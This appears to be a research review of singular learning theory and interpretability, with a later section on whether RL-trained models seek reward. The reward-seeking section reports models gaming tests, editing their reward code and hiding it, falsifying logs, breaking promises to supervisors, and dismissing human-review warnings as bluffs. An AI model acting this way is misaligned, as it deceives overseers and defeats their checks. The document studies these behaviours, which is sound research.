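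Panwar and colleagues had already observed networks generalising first and memorising later, so this was an explanation of a known effect. But it also had two implications that nobody had checked. The LLC of the memorising solution should rise with the length of the list, and it should overtake the LLC of ridge regression at about the length where networks start to generalise first. Carroll and colleagues measured the LLC of the finished networks and found both. These measurements could have contradicted the explanation, so it is more credible than one that only fits the facts it was designed to fit.

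Some of their results fit the explanation less well. It requires the LLC of the memorising networks to keep rising as the list of rules grows, but the LLC stopped rising at about 32 rules. Carroll and colleagues suggested that these networks might have memorised the longer lists only imperfectly. The formula also implies that a network trained on any finite list should eventually switch from ridge regression to memorising, but networks trained on more than 362 rules never did. Carroll and colleagues did not determine whether the networks were too small, the training was too short, or gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning in a way that matters here. They also used finished networks as stand-ins for the solutions that shaped training, and it is unclear whether a network that passes close to ridge regression is in the same state as one that settles there.

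Similar effects in classification have two rival explanations, neither of which uses the LLC. One is that networks acquire in-context learning faster than they memorise. The other is that in-context learning is more accurate at first for rare categories, but memorising overtakes it as the network sees more examples of each. Carroll and colleagues regard their account as more general, so the explanations may be compatible, but nobody has yet run an experiment for which they predict different outcomes.

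### How much structure forms suddenly

The stages in the LLC curves don't show how much of a network's structure forms at sudden transitions. Boundaries are placed where the curve briefly levels off, and everything between them counts as a stage, so stages and boundaries cover all of training by definition. The second stage of the regression model lasted 39,000 steps. Even a network that learned everything gradually, with a few slow spells, would have stages. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, and thought that only large-scale changes would show up in the LLC of a whole network.

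Most of the evidence about sudden changes in larger models comes from researchers who did not use SLT. Kendiukhov's August 2025 review relied mainly on Anthropic's study of 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, the ability to learn from context improved sharply after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. The review does not mention SLT or the LLC. In it, Kendiukhov calls for a unified theory of how networks develop, evidently believing that no one had supplied one.

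A much longer review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), does discuss the LLC. The studies it collects only partly support the phase-transition hypothesis. In one, researchers grouped training examples whose losses fell at similar times and found concepts that a network learned abruptly, with no visible sudden change in the overall loss. This fits Murfet's explanation of why the loss curves of large models look smooth.

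Other studies found sudden changes in behaviour without sudden changes in structure. Networks trained on modular addition can memorise the training answers long before they generalise. The circuit for the general solution grows gradually in the meantime, and performance on new problems jumps only once that circuit dominates. In another experiment, many attention heads slowly became more like induction heads, and together they produced a sharp improvement. The hypothesis that most important structure forms at phase transitions is therefore too strong. Some structure forms gradually instead, and a sudden improvement in performance is not enough to tell which has happened.

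It is even less certain that the sudden changes are Bayesian phase transitions. Chen and colleagues demonstrated one in their toy network. The shift from generalising to memorising is the best candidate in a transformer, but Carroll and colleagues claimed only that it qualitatively resembles a Bayesian phase transition.

The founders of developmental interpretability worried that each transition might involve nearly the whole network. That worry looks less serious now. The attention heads that Wang and colleagues followed changed at different times and in different ways, so researchers can break development down into parts, at least in a small model.

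### The claim about key predictions

Barez and colleagues accept that changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC) coincide with recognisable events in training, and call this the programme's central empirical result. But they describe the evidence as "largely retrospective", because researchers detected the transitions after training and matched them to events they already knew about. Nobody has used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all research on early warning signs inside networks has the same limitation, and that nobody has shown the refined LLCs work beyond toy models.

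Timaeus's claim to have verified key predictions depends on which results one counts:

| Result | Forecast in advance? | Visible without SLT? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian switch from pentagon to hexagon | Yes, with an approximate number of examples | Yes, but only after the fact |
| Loss falls as complexity rises in the toy network | The direction only | The drops in loss, yes |
| Stages in two small transformers | That stages would exist, but not when | Partly |
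| Stages in which the LLC falls | Yes, but the loss was not always flat | Other measures had shown similar effects |
| Different heads matter for code | Yes | Probably, by disabling heads |
| Multigram circuit | No | Disabling heads had not revealed it |
| Generalising first, memorising later | No, but the trend in the LLC followed from the explanation | The effect, yes |

The claim is fair if the key predictions are that networks learn in stages and that the local learning coefficient (LLC) reflects those stages, but too generous if they also include the link between singular learning theory (SLT) and gradient descent. The only numerical prediction was about a switch under Bayesian sampling, and that switch never occurred under gradient descent.

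Carroll and colleagues' explanation implies that the longer the list of rules, the more steps a network should take before it stops using ridge regression. Researchers could test the explanation more strictly by measuring this delay for a few short lists, using the losses and LLCs to forecast it for longer ones, and publishing the forecasts before training the networks.

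## Attempts to shape training with singular learning theory

When the local learning coefficient (LLC) changes at the same time as an event in training, it might reflect what drives the event or only correlate with it. An intervention is a harder test, because researchers have to predict the effect of a change in the training data before they train a new network, and their prediction may be wrong.

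Passing such a test is weak evidence for singular learning theory (SLT) if people could have predicted the same result using common sense. For example, they can predict without SLT that a network trained without French text will be bad at French.

### Susceptibilities

To choose an intervention, researchers need to know how each piece of data affects each part of a network. Timaeus measures this with susceptibilities, which describe how much a part of the network, such as an attention head, responds to a little extra weight on one token in one context. The term comes from physics, where it can describe how much a material's magnetisation changes in a magnetic field.

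The estimate uses the same noisy random walk as the LLC of a single head. At each step, researchers record φ, the rise in the network's average loss L above its trained value, and the gap between the loss on the chosen token, ℓ, and L. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the two:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Suppose the walk visits two settings of the head equally often. In the first, φ is 0.01 and the token's loss is 0.6 above average. In the second, φ is 0.03 and the token's loss is 0.2 above average. The covariance between φ and the loss is −0.002, so χ is 0.002. Extra weight on the token would make the second setting more probable, because it predicts the token better, and the average of φ would rise. The head's LLC is that average multiplied by a constant, so a positive susceptibility means extra weight on the token would make the head more complex.

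In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet measured the susceptibilities of all 16 heads in a small language model and combined them into one score per token to show how susceptibilities reflect induction. The score separates the induction heads and the heads that feed them from the rest of the model. In a passage about mice that lack the enzyme cytosolic phospholipase A2alpha, the enzyme's name gets a strongly negative score only from its second appearance, when there is an earlier occurrence to copy.

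Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, made the same kind of measurement in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar values. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from those that mark italics, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign share a cluster. Susceptibilities therefore reflect a token's role in its context as well as its identity.

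About half of the clusters (259) matched features that sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for splitting a network's activations into interpretable parts, had found in a model five times larger. The clusters also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although clustering the larger models from scratch gave fewer groups, between 241 and 358. They did not retrain any models, so the results support using susceptibilities to interpret a network but do not test whether anyone can use them to change one.

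### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet run the measurement backwards. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each part of the network and a column for each piece of data. For small changes dh in the weights of the data, the changes in structure are

dμ = χ dh

If researchers choose the change in structure they want, the pseudo-inverse of χ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce it:

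dh = χ⁺ dμ

Wang and Murfet call this "patterning". They first tried it on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter design that Hoogland and colleagues used to find stages in training. They multiplied the loss on tokens with strongly negative induction scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks with each multiplier.

Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a multiplier of 0, but formed earlier and worked better with a multiplier of 2 or 4. The unaltered networks typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

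Suppressing induction had the side effect of changing how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In the runs that Wang and Murfet compared, every altered network had a higher loss on ordinary text than the unaltered one, and the network without induction had the highest loss.

This is weak evidence for SLT. Induction heads predict repeated phrases, so almost any theory implies that they won't form if repeated phrases don't count in training. The calculation did find the relevant tokens automatically, but it took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

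Wang and Murfet also altered two structures by hand. In a map of the original model's susceptibilities, spaces form a fin-shaped group ordered by how many spaces come before them. Shortening long runs of spaces in the training data broke up this fin, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets produced a new fin for brackets. They chose both changes by looking at the map, so these experiments did not test the equation.

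### Choosing between two algorithms

The second main experiment in *Patterning* is a better test. Networks had to decide whether strings of brackets were properly nested, as (()()) is. The training data left out strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Its answers on the omitted strings show which method it learned.

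Both methods reach the same loss, so under SLT the one with the lower LLC should win. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one method more than the other. They compared susceptibilities in networks that had learned each method and found two useful types of string, both of which either method rejects:

- "Almost nested" strings, such as (()))), are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. These should make nesting more complex.
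- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets are ahead for much of the string. These should make counting more complex.

They replaced some of the original examples with extra strings of one type and trained 100 networks on each dataset. A score of 1 on the omitted strings means a network checks nesting, and 0 means it counts.

| Training data | Expected shift | Average score |
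|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Towards counting | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | Towards nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts were in the predicted direction, and with more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count rather than to check nesting. Common sense does not clearly predict this, since a teacher who wanted pupils to check nesting might well give them more such strings. The result is the best evidence so far that differences in the LLC help determine which solution gradient descent finds.

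The second shift, however, happened for a different reason than Wang and Murfet had predicted. They expected almost equal strings to raise the LLC of counting, but the measured LLC fell for both methods, and fell more for nesting. They suggested that the equation, which holds for tiny changes in the data, had failed for a large one. They also used their own judgment in choosing the data. Some of the strings that most favoured nesting were hard to interpret, so they based their rule on others that were nearly as extreme.

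### Correcting a reward model

Eight months later, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a real problem. All three researchers were by then at Resolution, which Timaeus had merged into. The problem was that reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, often learn to favour long or heavily formatted answers. Developers train reward models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred.

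A benchmark called RM-Bench measures this bias. In its easy comparisons the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in its hard ones the incorrect answer is. Wang and colleagues asked for a higher loss on the easy comparisons and a lower loss on the others, and calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs. They then retrained a reward model based on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. These are the averages of five runs:

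| Test | Original accuracy | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal (both answers in the same style) | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 percentage points to 17, so style mattered much less. But the model did not get better at judging content, since it lost almost exactly as much on the easy comparisons as it gained on the hard ones and did slightly worse when style was equal.

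Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the pairs by length alone. This overcorrected: the model did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell much more than it did with susceptibility weighting. The susceptibilities therefore contributed something that length did not. A rival method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a finished model. It improved results on hard comparisons by up to 13.2 points in a different reward model without retraining, whereas computing the susceptibilities alone took Wang and colleagues about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

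The study's most useful result may be its explanation of a side effect. On safety questions that deserve an answer, accuracy on the easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the model was choosing refusals far too often. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. When Wang and colleagues set these weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on hard comparisons remained.

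This is data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples. The usual tool is the influence function, which estimates the effect of each example from the curvature of the loss. Susceptibilities use covariances instead, and here they amount to the "Bayesian influence function" that Philipp Kreer and colleagues proposed in 2025. Other researchers have used ordinary influence functions to prune the training data of reward models. Comparing the two methods on the same model would show whether SLT's version works better.

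Wang and colleagues reduced the side effect in another way by setting separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. Accuracy on the easy safety comparisons then fell by only 1.7 points. The gain on hard comparisons was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

Without new susceptibility calculations, the weights also raised accuracy on hard comparisons in other models, by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but only 2.8 points in a Llama model from Meta. If this holds more widely, developers could calculate weights on a small model and use them on a larger one in the same family.

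As a test of SLT, the study is weaker than the bracket experiment. Wang and colleagues tried several targets and strengths of change before choosing which to use. They used RM-Bench both to set the target and to score the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The change was also far too large for the equation to apply strictly. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They acknowledge that the method's success at this strength is an experimental finding and does not follow from the theory.

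### From predictors to agents

All of these networks learned from fixed datasets, and the original theorems do not cover agents, whose data depend on their own actions. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott and colleagues extended the free energy formula to agents by replacing the loss with regret, G, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward a policy expects:

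F ≈ nG + λ log n

Here n is the number of episodes and λ is the policy's LLC. The proof only covers environments where no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point, even by luck.

A Bayesian learner should therefore start with simple policies that have high regret and move to complex ones with low regret. Elliott and colleagues predicted that agents trained by gradient descent would do the same, and that the LLC would rise whenever regret suddenly fell. Other researchers had already seen agents learn in stages, so the new part of the prediction was the rise in the LLC.

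They tested this with a simplified version of the cheese maze, an open grid without inner walls. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. They estimated the LLC in 25 networks trained with the same settings:

| Phase | Policy | Average LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Head for the top left, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
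| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

The LLC jumped when regret dropped, as predicted. It also fell slowly during the last phase of every run, while the policy hardly changed. This fits Murfet's earlier forecast of periods in which complexity falls and performance stays flat.

Elliott and colleagues identified these three policies by watching many runs, rather than predicting them from the theory. One would also expect a policy that uses the cheese's position to be more complex than one that ignores it, so the order of the LLCs is modest evidence.

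Timing would be better evidence, but the results on timing are mixed. Elliott and colleagues varied how often the cheese could be placed anywhere and how heavily the agent discounted delayed rewards. With some settings, the networks skipped the second policy. With the others, a simple formula gave the step at which networks reached the second policy to within about 9%, but the team fitted the formula to the results rather than deriving it from the free energy.

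The fitted formula agrees with the theory on only one of the two settings. Heavier discounting increases the advantage of short routes, so agents should leave the first policy sooner, and they did. According to the team, increasing how often the cheese can be placed anywhere should also give agents more reason to leave, but in the fitted formula it delays the move.

The extension to agents matters for alignment because it offers an explanation of goal misgeneralization. If training in one typical run had stopped after about 2,000 steps, the agent would have headed for the corner instead of the cheese. After n episodes, a Bayesian learner still favors the simpler policy if that policy's advantage in λ exceeds (n / log n) times its disadvantage in regret. With an advantage of 200, roughly the gap between the last two phases, and a disadvantage of 0.1, the learner would switch policies at about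 20,000 episodes. With a disadvantage of 0.01, it would switch at about 250,000. The wrong goal would therefore last longest when it reduces training reward only slightly.

The experiment also fits poorly with shard theory, whose supporters expected an agent's early values to influence its later ones. These agents first went to the corner but ended up going straight to the cheese. The test for the third phase allowed some deviation, so a weak pull towards the corner could have survived. Turner had also agreed that training with cheese in many places might produce something close to a pure cheese-seeker.

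### What Timaeus promised for 2025

In early 2025, Timaeus said it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow-up work on susceptibilities, around April | Delivered. The first paper came out that month |
| Theoretical limits on compressing stolen weights, by April | Partly delivered in October, without a usable limit |
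| Telling memorisation from generalisation in evaluations, by April | Not part of the compression, susceptibility or patterning papers |
| Measuring how robust alignment training is, and predicting vulnerability to jailbreaks and backdoors | Not part of those papers either |
| Models with tens of billions of parameters | The LLC reached 6.9 billion in 2025, and susceptibilities 9 billion in 2026 |

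The work on compression has a practical purpose. Someone who steals a model has to copy its parameters out of the developer's network, and a smaller file is easier to smuggle out. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, argued that the LLC determines how coarsely one can round the parameters. If a network has d parameters and the loss may rise by ε, the number of bits needed for each parameter is roughly

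(λ / d) × log₂(1/ε)

Doubling the LLC should therefore double the bits needed. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, and compared that level of rounding with the estimated LLC at many stages of training. Over much of training, a straight line explained about 98% of the variation. This comparison is a useful independent check on LLC estimates.

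A developer cannot use these results to work out how much a thief could compress a stolen model. Urdshals and colleagues describe them as a path towards evaluating the limits of compression, and warn that the estimated LLC probably differs from the true one. A 0.5 rise in the loss is also a lot of damage, since it cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39%.

Timaeus may have pursued the two missing safety applications in other work. In these studies, it came close to its target scale but did not reach it. The 27-billion-parameter reward model does not count toward that target, because Wang and colleagues reused weights from the 9-billion-parameter model and did not measure susceptibilities in the larger one.

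None of these results predicts an alignment-relevant behaviour of a frontier model. The closest is the reward-model study, which reduced an already known bias in an open model far smaller than frontier models. Wang and Murfet suggest that patterning could one day stop a network from developing structures for deception or seeking power, but they call such uses prospective. Researchers would first have to learn what those structures look like, and the experiments so far started from behaviours that a benchmark or a simple test could already detect.

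## Whether models trained by reinforcement seek reward

The shard theory claim tested most directly in language models is that trained agents mostly do not aim at reward. Turner argued for it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that grew out of conversations with Pope. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. He accepted that such agents could exist but denied that reinforcement learning tends to produce them.

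### Turner's argument

Turner imagined an AI that puts trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. The network is processing trash and cans when the reward arrives, so the updates strengthen tendencies such as grabbing trash when it is in view. Suppose the AI later works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again, but nothing in the AI's history gives it a reason to want that. If the AI cares about clearing up trash, it even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about the button instead.

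A very small policy shows the mechanism. It decides whether to grab something by adding up three weighted cues:

P(grab) = σ(w₁ × trash + w₂ × blue + w₃ × reward)

The function σ turns the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%. The "trash" cue is 1 when trash is in view, and the "blue" cue is 1 when the wall is blue. The "reward" cue is 1 when the network represents that grabbing will bring reward. If the agent grabs and earns a reward of 1, a policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 adds 1 − P(grab) to the weight of every cue that was 1 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

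Suppose all the weights start at zero, and the agent grabs some trash in a blue room without representing reward. The weights for trash and blue rise to 0.5, but the weight for reward stays at zero, so expecting a reward still has no effect on what the agent does. The agent now grabs trash 73% of the time in a blue room and 62% of the time elsewhere.

Turner responded to the objection that an agent might think about reward early in training and have that thought reinforced. He asked why anyone should expect this more than an obsession with blue walls. But if the reward cue had been 1, its weight would have risen as much as the weight for trash. Varied training could even favour the reward cue. If an agent succeeds once at each of three tasks, each with its own cue, and represents the coming reward every time, the reward cue ends up with a weight of about 1.17, while no task cue's weight exceeds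 0.5. Turner mentioned this possibility for agents with many different tasks, but pointed out that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay, which had originally said that policy gradients reinforce whatever computations came before the reward. He wrote instead that policy gradients make certain actions more likely in certain situations, without necessarily strengthening the computations that led to those actions.

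Some people argued that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who aim at it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and reaching red objects. This refutes the claim that reward optimizers are inevitable, but it gives no reason to think they are less likely than the alternatives.

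Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thought they did not apply to realistic agents. He argued that the same reasoning would imply that anyone would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, and that an agent that tried every action, as the theorems assume, would soon destroy itself.

### Agents that plan for reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which do not give the agent a model of the world to plan with. He had already made an exception for AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, but thought it irrelevant to real systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, also falls outside the limit, because its designers built it to search possible continuations before each move for those most likely to win.

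A critic replied that model-free training can itself produce an agent that plans for reward. Suppose only the left of two levers gives reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and if researchers stop training and move the reward to the other lever, it keeps pulling left. Now suppose researchers train a network with memory, show it its past rewards, and keep switching which lever gives reward. With its parameters frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times after a switch and then changes to the other one. The same kind of update trained both networks, but the one with memory has learned to track and seek reward.

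The network with memory is a good counterexample to any argument based only on the training method, because it could see its rewards and tracking them helped with its task. But it doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, since getting the payout is the whole task and the agent never has to choose between the two.

*Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* argues that the researchers who design the algorithms are trying to build systems that maximise reward, so they could keep changing their methods until they get one. One reply accepted that this pressure exists but suggested that it was probably too weak to determine the goals of trained policies.

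### Three things called reward hacking

By 2025 language models were often exploiting flaws in their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted him. He answered that the usual name for it, "reward hacking", covers different things. Coding examples make them easier to separate:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | A model hardcodes the expected answers to the tests instead of writing the function. |
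| Reward tampering | A model edits the script that computes its reward so that the script always returns the maximum. |
| Reward optimization | A model ignores the style its user wants because it expects another style to earn more reward, and reward is its main aim. |

Reward optimization is harder to observe than specification gaming or reward tampering because it is a motive rather than a behavior. A model can hardcode answers out of habit, without seeking reward, and a model that does seek reward will write code that actually solves the problem whenever that scores best.

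Gaming and tampering can be hard to tell apart. One model that had to minimise a function's running time overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the reward mechanism, and gaming if the timer is only an instrument that the mechanism reads. One commenter preferred to call it gaming and compared the timer to a camera.

Specification gaming can persist despite instructions against it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a test in which the rate of specification gaming was 80% with the original prompt, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use methods that the task's designer likely intended. These results show that the model did not reliably do what people asked, but not whether it was seeking reward.

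### Sycophancy to Subterfuge

The best-known experiment on reward tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained an experimental version of Claude on a series of tasks with flaws it could exploit. The early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with users' politics and for flattery. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

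Turner reported that the model changed its reward function in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Anthropic's announcement gave a higher count of 45 in 32,768 (about 0.14%). In seven of those cases, the model also altered a test that might have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful, without the series of flawed tasks, never tampered in 100,000 trials.

Turner took the low rate as support for his claim, since the model nearly always left an obviously broken reward function alone. But rare tampering is only modest evidence that a model does not care about reward, because a model that wanted reward might fail to notice the opportunity or expect to be caught. The comparison with the helpful model also shows that rewarding milder exploits can lead to tampering that nobody trained.

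### Turner's review of his essay

Turner reviewed the essay in December 2025. He had gone as far as drafting a post that conceded a partial error about reward hacking, before deciding that the essay had never been about specification gaming. He stood by three claims:

- Reward is not an agent's goal by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement will not primarily optimize the reward signal.

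Only the last is a prediction about how trained systems behave, and Turner withdrew one of his arguments for it. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, before it had a concept of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. In the small policy above, the reward cue could be 1 from the first update.

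Partly for this reason, Turner now thought reward optimization was more likely than he had in 2022. He also thought a model might copy the stereotype of a clever AI that always wants reward, and that developers could easily make a language model prioritize reward if they tried. But he still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he registered two forecasts.

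The first fails if a published result shows a system trained by reinforcement that meets all of these conditions:

- It chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard training, with no instructions to maximise reward and no demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

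The second forecast fails only if the first fails and there is also evidence that the model was not just acting out what it had read about AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by replicating the result in a model that never saw text about AI, by showing that the result persists when stereotypes about misbehaving AI are removed, or by credibly tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

The condition about influencing the signal makes the first forecast harder to disprove than the claim it is supposed to test. Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer did not require tampering or deception, so it would include a model that reliably gave up the task to get a high score from its grader. But the forecast would still hold if that model simply submitted answers that scored well.

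### Wanting to solve the task

Another researcher broadly agreed with Turner about pure reward optimizers but was less reassured. The researcher thought that models like OpenAI's reasoning model o3 have come to want to "solve the task", at least in some coding contexts. On this view, the models try new tricks that training never specifically rewarded, and their version of solving the task, which can include tampering with the code that tests their work, is closer to reward than to what people intended. The researcher doubted that o3 would seize its reward signal if it could, but thought that stronger versions of this drive could be dangerous for much the same reasons.

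One participant in the discussion thought it mattered little in practice whether a model seeks reward, because a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Models that keep learning after deployment might still have one, however. Another participant replied that a true reward optimizer would require a different strategy, in which developers worried less about getting the model to pursue the objective they trained it on and more about protecting the reward function.

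### Reasoning about reward during o3's training

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, in which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied o3 during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how its environment might grade or monitor it, even when the task didn't mention this. It also searched more often for a grader in its files. The change also appeared in a task where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain it.

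In one test, the model reasoned about an increasingly wide range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya often could not tell from the chain of thought why the model had acted as it did.

Turner listed four things a model could mean by a phrase like "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model might use "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeat how AIs reason in text it has read. It might want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. The model could say and do the same things in all four cases.

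Safety training makes a model's motives harder to identify. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of the preceding stage to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its old ones. In another test, where high scores would block the model's deployment, both rates rose.

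*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test. The prompt includes an instruction about which number to output and a hint that a different choice earns the reward. The late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved near the end of this stage) followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the hint was in an obscure programming language, or when the prompt included a warning that humans would review such cases. In some of the cases with a warning, it had reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

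Some people concluded that the late checkpoint just wanted reward in the current task. One commenter argued that a model with a secret long-term plan would not misbehave so openly. The experimenter replied that the model had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to expect open misbehaviour to have bad consequences for it. A model with long-term aims could still have learned to seek reward directly because doing so worked. The experimenter concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

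### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The strongest experiment so far does not rely on the chain of thought. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and measured how the models' behaviour changed. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

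Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that described what the grader rewarded. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because models tend to recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between its user and a grader as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. A model that does this looks loyal to the user, but it may only be trying to please whoever set the test.

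A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style may assume that users like it too. To rule this out, the documents gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. The team trained two copies of each model, with the preferences reversed in the second, and measured:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the other authority prefers it

The most important test used two copies of the model. One was told that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other was told the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only with that tool.

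| o3 checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of the gap comes from the copy taught that the grader rewarded honesty. That copy usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. This is hard to explain if the model's only goal is to finish tasks. In a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, the gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

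Højmark and colleagues made similar measurements with harmless choices of coding style, using four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks. During training, the gap in the grader's favour grew in conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Gaps changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

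They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a setting where the models learned to cheat by editing test files. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average grader gap for one coding style from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the models became more responsive to a grader's style preferences.

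Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, each trained to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the beliefs had not taken hold. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways. The trend during training comes from a single run, without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks.

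Even so, this is the best evidence against Turner's broad claim. In the promise test, the late checkpoint followed the grader whether that meant breaking its word or giving up the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives a plainer example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 because a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

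The study contradicts neither of Turner's forecasts. It does not show a model choosing reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, and following a grader's preference is not an attempt to influence the reward signal. The study also does not show that reward is the model's final aim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether approval is its final aim or a way to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to its values, and the two cases look the same while a grader is watching.

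### Habits or flexible pursuit

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on more recent systems, argues that much of their bad behaviour in ordinary use comes from habits that earned reward in training. It gives the example of a model that keeps making its work look more successful than it is, even after the user explains that they dislike this and the model agrees. A model that was flexibly trying to please its user, or even to fool a careless judge, would change its approach.

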